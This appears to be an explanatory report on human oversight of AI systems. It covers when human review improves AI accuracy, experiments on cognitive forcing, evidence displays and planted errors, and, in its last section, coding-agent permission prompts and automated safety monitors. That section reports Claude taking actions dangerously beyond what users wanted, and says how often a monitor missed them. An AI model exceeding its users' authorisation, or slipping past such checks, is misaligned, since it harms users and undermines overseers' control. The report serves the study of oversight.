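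Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of cases right, and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *g* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a − a × b + (1 − a) × g

The person improves on the AI only if the last term, the errors corrected, is larger than the middle one, the right answers spoiled. Rearranging gives

g / b > a / (1 − a)

The required ratio rises steeply as the AI gets better, because there are more right answers to spoil for every error to correct.

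| Accuracy of the AI | g/b must exceed | Most right answers a person can spoil if they correct 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

An AI that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices. If a reviewer corrects 40 of them but wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 invoices the AI got right, the two together make 59 more errors than the AI alone.

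A reviewer can still meet the condition by rarely overriding the AI. Someone who changes an answer only when they have clear evidence that it is wrong may correct few errors, but will rarely replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If correcting an error helps *k* times as much as spoiling a right answer hurts, the person needs k × g/b to exceed a/(1 − a). With an AI that is 99% accurate and a *k* of 20, g/b only has to exceed about 5. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where it may be worth including people who prevent a few very harmful errors even if the AI is more accurate on average.

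### Why different errors matter more than average skill

Whether a person can improve on an AI's results depends on which cases they get right, rather than on their overall accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right. A reviewer who would get 88 right alone, but fails on the same ten cases as the AI, cannot correct any of its errors. A reviewer who would get only 60 right alone, including six that the AI gets wrong, could raise the total to 96.

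To reach 96, the second reviewer would have to override the AI on only those six cases. If they insisted on their own answer every time, the total would fall to 60. Synergy therefore requires that the person and the AI make different errors, and that someone or something can tell which of them is right.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people and an AI on 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers of AI face, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or a model is lying. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

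Always choosing the better answer from Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored lower than pairing either model with people, because Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. But the researchers chose questions that models found hard, and people would have less to add in work that models do well.

The ability to tell who is right may depend on skill at the task after all. The researchers who tested people on hotel reviews also had them classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Thomas Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. His explanation fits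 the results on both tasks, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

### Experiments up to 2023

The hotel and bird tasks are part of a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI to the person or AI alone. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

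| People with AI compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
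| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to outperform both when the person was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea for a picture or a report while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance,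 too few to show whether that works better.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think this is because people rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study gave them 30 cases and never told them the right answers. When people were given explanations but not told the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people were given both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the confidence interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied whether people were told the right answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

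These experiments are dated, since nearly all of them used AI much weaker than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope for improvement.

### Results with newer models

The evidence so far does not support this hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of the work. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

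The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI alone and so could not tell whether the combination beat it. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably much weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model would make synergy harder to achieve unless people also got better at overriding it.

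Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for designs that divide the work, but it is only a correlation. The researchers tested many characteristics like this one without correcting for the number of tests, and they advise treating the finding as an idea for future experiments.

Shi and colleagues show in more detail what can go wrong when people see an AI's work first. They tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table applies the override condition to their results, treating the committee's answer as final.

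| Committee's help | Compared with | AI's errors corrected (g) | AI's right answers spoiled (b) | g/b | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Three possible answers | Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| None | Gemini | 36% | 22% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 22% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Both kinds of help made people less likely to be right when the AI was wrong. With the smaller questions, the committee still scored about one percentage point higher than Gemini alone, because it changed only half as many right answers to wrong ones as before. A design can therefore produce a little synergy while making people worse at catching the AI's errors.

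That may be a bad trade for oversight. Unaided committees were right 89.7% of the time on detailed plans that would have led an agent to do something unsafe. Their accuracy fell to 81.2% with three possible answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions. The comparisons were not a proper randomised test of the two kinds of help, so some of the difference may have other causes.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, people seldom picked the right one, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. On a set of questions about lying, they picked it only 11% of the time. The smaller questions were meant to draw on what people knew, but in a test of cultural knowledge Gemini had already answered 96% of them, so most people had only its answers to review.

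Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, and their improvement on questions the model got wrong was not statistically significant.

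People and language models can, however, do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with recommendations from a language model. They did about 10% better than people without the model or the model without people, whichever did better. All three arrangements also used a conventional optimisation program, so the best one combined people, a language model and that program. People who manage stock see how their orders turn out, which may have helped them learn when to overrule the model.

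### Two ways to divide the work in radiology

Most of these designs leave the person to combine their own opinion of a case with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how well experts do this. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers judged everyone's answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

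The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists also had patients' histories, which the AI lacked and which improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

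Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The model that best fitted their behaviour was roughly

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its estimate minus the log-odds of the condition's usual frequency. An ideal reasoner would remove from this evidence whatever the radiologist already knew, then add the rest to the log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate, giving both a weight of 1.

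Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI, which also detected the shadow, puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease, and the formula raises their estimate to about 50%. But the AI may have detected nothing else, and rated the shadow as less suspicious than the radiologist did. In that case the estimate should have stayed the same or fallen.

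The experiment used an algorithm published in 2019, and radiologists might learn to use a better one over time. In the hospital system described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They could have learned to use the AI better or become less careful in checking its findings. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

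The Swedish MASAI trial used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Swedish screening normally uses two. In the trial's AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the reduction in reading work, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates.

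| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work for radiologists | 44% less | |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the most demanding test, because they include those the radiologists missed. Finding more cancers at screening is less conclusive, since some might never have caused harm. The trial aimed to show that the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was no more than 20% higher under the AI arrangement, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

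In MASAI, AI assigned cases to radiologists and also showed them its marks and scores. The trial shows that this arrangement can cut reading work by almost half without a measurable loss of safety, while a radiologist still looks at every scan. It only partly supports using AI to assign cases instead of advising radiologists, because it cannot separate the benefits of the two. It also cannot show synergy, because it had no group in which AI worked alone.

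Another way to avoid double counting is to keep the two opinions separate until both are complete. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but it adds work, whereas MASAI's arrangement reduced it.

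### Learning to defer

MASAI assigned readers based on the AI's estimate of risk, without considering which scans people read better than the AI does. In learning to defer, developers train a model to identify the cases that people handle better than the AI. Xu and colleagues credit early versions to David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020.

The training data consist of past cases with the right answer and a person's answer. For each case, the model either answers or passes the case on. If it answers, its training penalises it for its own errors. If it passes the case on, the penalty is for the person's errors, plus a charge for the person's time. It should therefore learn to pass on a case when

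person's chance of being right − cost of their time > AI's chance of being right

A simpler system hands a person every case where the AI's confidence falls below some threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two systems can differ. It sets the threshold at 80% and ignores time.

| Scan | AI's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
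|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 97% | AI answers | AI answers |
| Blurred | 60% | 55% | Radiologist answers | AI answers |
| Shows an unusual implant | 85% | 95% | AI answers | Radiologist answers |

The threshold gets both difficult scans wrong, because a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for a person.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their data that chest X-rays would be best handled by assigning most patients to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. Many more patients would belong in the last group if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own reading. The researchers did not run a trial of radiologists working under such a system.

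With language models and more varied questions, sorting has achieved little so far. Xu and colleagues chose between the person's and the model's answers according to how confident each was, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people right on only 8.9% of questions, so sorting could not have improved accuracy much. The potential gain was larger in Shi and colleagues' study, but the best sorting rule for each of 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person or the model alone.

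Sorting fails mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. If we randomly pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet's confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement within the human committee was a worse guide, at 64%. Shi and colleagues also trained a sorting system for a small open model on records of when people and the model had each been right, which is close to learning to defer, but it produced no consistent gain.

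Even a system that sorts cases well between people and AI can go out of date. It learns from people's past performance, but they may do worse once they see only the hard cases, or lose practice on the kinds the AI has taken over. Sorting by confidence also means that a benefits claim the AI gets wrong with high confidence never reaches a caseworker, so an office that relies on such a system would also need to send caseworkers a random sample of the confident decisions.

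## Which design features have been shown to keep people engaged?

Sending the right cases to a caseworker helps only if the caseworker examines them properly. Designers have tried making people think before they accept an answer, showing them more of the evidence, handing work back to them at intervals and planting errors for them to find. Several of these features have helped in experiments, but they usually had drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on people who oversee AI agents.

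### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a delay, that interrupts a quick judgment and makes someone reason about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people chose for themselves first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

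| Outcome | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, but they would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. Forcing also didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without it, and that drop would cancel most of the gain.

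People also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people rated the most helpful designs worst, although the average difference in liking was small (3.6 out of 5 with forcing, 3.8 without) and not statistically significant. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could still pick the one that lets more errors through. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

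Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies and contributed to alert fatigue among doctors.

The effect may depend on what people have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. They compared questions about the plan's hidden assumptions with "what if" questions about changing a step. People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often, but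 neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

Some people form an opinion before they see an AI's recommendation, without being prompted to. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, participants often decided while patient information was still arriving, so they could compare a recommendation at the end with their own view. Adding the recommendation to an AI summary did not significantly change their decisions.

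### When do explanations help?

An explanation meant to help people spot faulty reasoning may instead lead them to accept wrong answers more readily, because they take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Showing the holiday payment beside its payslip, as in the rent claim described earlier, is a useful explanation because it makes the answer easy enough to check that checking is worthwhile.

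Leaving something for the person to work out may also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar.

An AI system can also report a concern without recommending a response. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or police to people in a crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased model recommended a response, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Other participants saw only a flag when the model predicted a risk of violence, and their decisions stayed unbiased, according to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency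 decisions*. The drawback is that people may disregard correct flags as well as biased ones.

### Showing the evidence or the agent's account of it

"Transparency" can mean showing what a machine is doing and why, or showing the data it works from. Wickens describes a test of showing the data, with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres, such as a climb, to keep aircraft apart. Controllers normally see traffic from above and have no picture of its vertical movement, so half the participants also saw a display of the aircraft's altitudes.

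The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Participants with the altitude display coped much better with this first failure. They also did slightly better while the aid was working and were more aware of the situation. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", whereas automating less would make failures less damaging but give up some of the routine benefit. Without the display, however, controllers had no picture of altitude at all, so overseers who already have the relevant data may gain less from a new display.

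Showing people an agent's own account of its work has done less well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Its standard display lists each step with screenshots. The team built a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

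| Outcome | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy comes to two judgments out of 48. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers. The new display saved some time, but people using it were more confident about the errors they missed. One likely reason is that it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong. In an earlier round with different displays, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

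*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to avoid relying on the agent's own account. It shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. If an agent moves a meeting, for example, a separate AI checks new screenshots to confirm that the date has changed and that a flight booking has not. The interface also shows which actions the user can undo. In an experiment with 37 people, the team replayed identical outcomes through this interface and a chat interface. People felt better able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more with the new interface. The checks are sensible, but people trusted the agent more even though it performed no better, and that does not show they would catch more of its errors.

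### Handing the work back

People may monitor a task better if they sometimes do it themselves. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a 1996 flight simulation. Participants flew and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and at first they caught few of the automation's failures. Partway through, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. Taking over helped both when everyone in a group did it at a set time and when only people who had been monitoring poorly did.

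This is a simple form of adaptive automation, and people go without the automation's help for only ten minutes. The experiment was too short to show how often people need a turn at the task or whether the benefit lasts for days. People could also take over its task immediately, whereas a programmer who takes over one part of an agent's half-finished software might spend most of the ten minutes working out what the agent has done.

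### Planting errors

Airport security software routinely inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are too rare for managers to assess each screener without these tests. The planted images also make weapons appear more often, which should make screeners more willing to report one. But it is hard to establish how much the practice improves detection of real weapons, because nobody knows how many of them get through.

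Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's work, and anyone who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is somewhat encouraging because programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their results. But every programmer saw their results, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

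Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring oversight than for improving it. The web-browsing study found that confidence is a poor measure, and activity can be misleading too. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange with an AI can be mindless if it consists mainly of replies such as "this did not work, fix this".

If planted errors look different from real ones, people will learn to spot only the planted ones. A company also has to remove every planted error before it does harm, which is easier when the error is in a draft letter than when an agent has already sent a payment.

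### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or so, which is too short to show what oversight is like as a job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

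The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and for the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it. In week 9 the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
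| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on tutors' feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| One update to the assistant, based on tutors' feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted continuing updates |
| Messages to students | Let tutors correct specific problems, but did little to connect them with students |
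| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors rarely discussed it, though one used it to take cases to colleagues |

After the changes, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery. Tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues argue that an interface cannot fix this if overseers' corrections don't reach the system. The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's errors they caught. The study therefore shows what made the work more bearable, which may help people stay attentive over months, but it doesn't show whether oversight improved.

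It also showed that the tutors had no agreed standard for a good answer. One realised that they had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. Without a standard for what counts as an error, any count of the errors overseers catch would be unreliable.

### Changing the job as well as the screen

Mitchell and colleagues list staffing remedies alongside changes to the interface, because a better interface won't help much if the overseer is exhausted or earns a bonus for every approval. They argue for these remedies but do not test them. In the table, "untested" means they report no trial with people overseeing AI agents.

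| Remedy | Closest evidence | Status with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | The 1996 flight simulation | Untested |
| Enforce breaks and split long jobs into shifts | Mackworth's clock test, where a half-hour break helped | Untested |
| Have overseers regularly do the work without AI | Indirect: beginners learned more when they coded without AI | Untested |
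| Separate overseers from people who gain by approval | Reasoning about incentives | Untested |
| Drop output targets and reward careful review | Reasoning about incentives | Untested |
| Plant errors | Airport screening | Used to measure detection by programmers, but untested as a remedy |
| Watch for shorter reviews with no fall in approvals | Studies of people using AI advice | Untested |
| Track whether overseers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | None: a new proposal | Untested |
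| Track whether an agent's output gets easier to skim as its overseer tires | None: a new proposal | Untested |

Unlike forcing questions, several of these features, including breaks, rotation and separate roles, don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time, so they can still work when that judgment is poor.

Separating roles seems worthwhile even without a trial, because the conflict of interest is easy to see. If a sales manager earns commission on orders that an agent prepares, someone else should approve the agent's discounts. That takes another person's time, the new overseer may know less about the customer, and a small firm may have nobody else to ask.

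Monitoring overseers needs more caution. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Monitoring may also stop measuring what it was meant to. If a company rewards long reviews, for example, people can leave a file open while they do something else.

### A worked design for a benefits office

Suppose ten caseworkers review 6,000 decisions a month from an agent that handles rent support, and the agent is right 95% of the time. The office has used an interdependence table to decide who does each step and has written down what counts as an error. The office could then combine four features.

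- **Judging first.** If a claimant has irregular income, the caseworker marks the one-off payments before seeing the agent's answer. The office selects these claims by type of income. If it selected the claims that the agent wanted to refuse, the extra step would give away the agent's answer.
- **Evidence beside each figure.** The caseworker sees every payment next to the payslip it came from, with no green ticks from the agent.
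- **Unassisted practice.** Each caseworker decides three claims a week without the agent, which takes perhaps an extra hour.
- **Planted errors.** The office copies mistakes from past appeals into 2% of claims. The software reveals each one after the caseworker decides, and restores the correct figures before any letter goes out.

The office tests the first two features for a month by randomly assigning half the claims to the old screen and half to the new one. Both halves include planted errors. Whenever someone overrides the agent on a real claim, a second caseworker decides the claim again without seeing the earlier answers. The results below are invented.

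| Measure | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Overrides that the second caseworker agreed with | 40 of 60 | 90 of 120 |
| Average time per claim | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

Detection of planted errors rises from 30% to 60% with the new screen, an increase whose margin of error runs from roughly 13 to 47 percentage points. That is enough to conclude that the new screen helps, but each caseworker saw only about six planted errors per screen, which is too few to rank the caseworkers.

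The second measure shows whether overrides improve on the agent's decisions. If each claim has only two possible outcomes, overrides raise accuracy whenever more than half of them are right, which is equivalent to the earlier condition for *g*/*b*. Overrides add a net 20 correct decisions with the old screen (40 − 20) and 60 with the new one (90 − 30).

The office should also have someone recheck a random sample of approved claims. If caseworkers really catch 60% of errors, about 2% of the claims they approve on the new screen should still be wrong. If 4% of the sample is wrong, the planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, and the office needs to plant harder ones.

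Two extra minutes on each of 3,000 claims adds up to 100 hours a month, or 2.5 hours for each of the 40 additional correct decisions. That is probably worth the time if a mistake could cost a family months of rent support, but not if the mistake is a wrong refund on a $15 shirt. The calculation leaves out unassisted practice, whose benefits might take months to appear. The office could measure those benefits by introducing the practice for half the caseworkers first and comparing how many planted errors the two groups catch six months later.

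## What happened when coding agents asked permission for each action?

The AI company Anthropic has planted dangerous commands to test people who supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, much as in the imaginary benefits office. The agent writes software on a user's computer by editing files and running commands. At first it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file or run almost any command.

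This arrangement had a better chance of working than most because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, the typical user was a developer who could read the commands and judge the risk. Even so, within weeks the company saw approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, nearly all of them harmless.

### How the gate came down

Anthropic first tried to make its agent ask less often. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox, where the agent can work without asking but cannot change files elsewhere or connect to unapproved websites. This cut the number of prompts by 84%. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the prompts they saw. By August they approved 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates suggest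 that people paid little attention to the prompts.

Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

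Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) offered an alternative in March. It noted that under the old default, users could not start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, an automated check handles most approvals. Claude can read files and edit those in the user's project without this check, since the user can review the edits later. A second AI model examines riskier actions, such as running commands or sending data over the internet. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user for approval.

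The check receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change may not be agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action.

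In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team subscribers. *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, now lists it as the starting mode for current versions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The documentation still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

OpenAI had similar trouble with its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users wrote overly broad rules, turned off the restrictions altogether or approved commands they did not fully understand. OpenAI built an automated reviewer, and sessions that use it stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

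OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines because nearly all of them are harmless. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people were careless, just as it didn't for the radiologists. Finding out whether people were paying attention required counting how many dangerous requests they caught.

### Testing people against the automated check

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated check.

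| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the check caught 89.0%. People in this role added almost nothing to what the check caught. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised detection only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

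Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their usual work.

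The testers may also have cared less about the outcome because they were not working on their own code, so a destructive command could not harm anything of theirs. Developers with their own database at risk would probably look harder. One programmer in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment said they would do so if the work were serious. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

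The check had an advantage because the commands were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test of an earlier version, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used deliberately ambiguous instructions and found a miss rate of 81%, which they attribute to the different kind of work.

Anthropic also stands to gain from the result. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a company article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to the August announcement, business users of auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss because of the company's interest, but the company chose the task, the commands and the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the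 default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

The study's larger limitation is that it compared the check with people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, which is about the weakest role a person could have. It did not test whether people do better when they see fewer prompts or when a prompt explains what a command would destroy.

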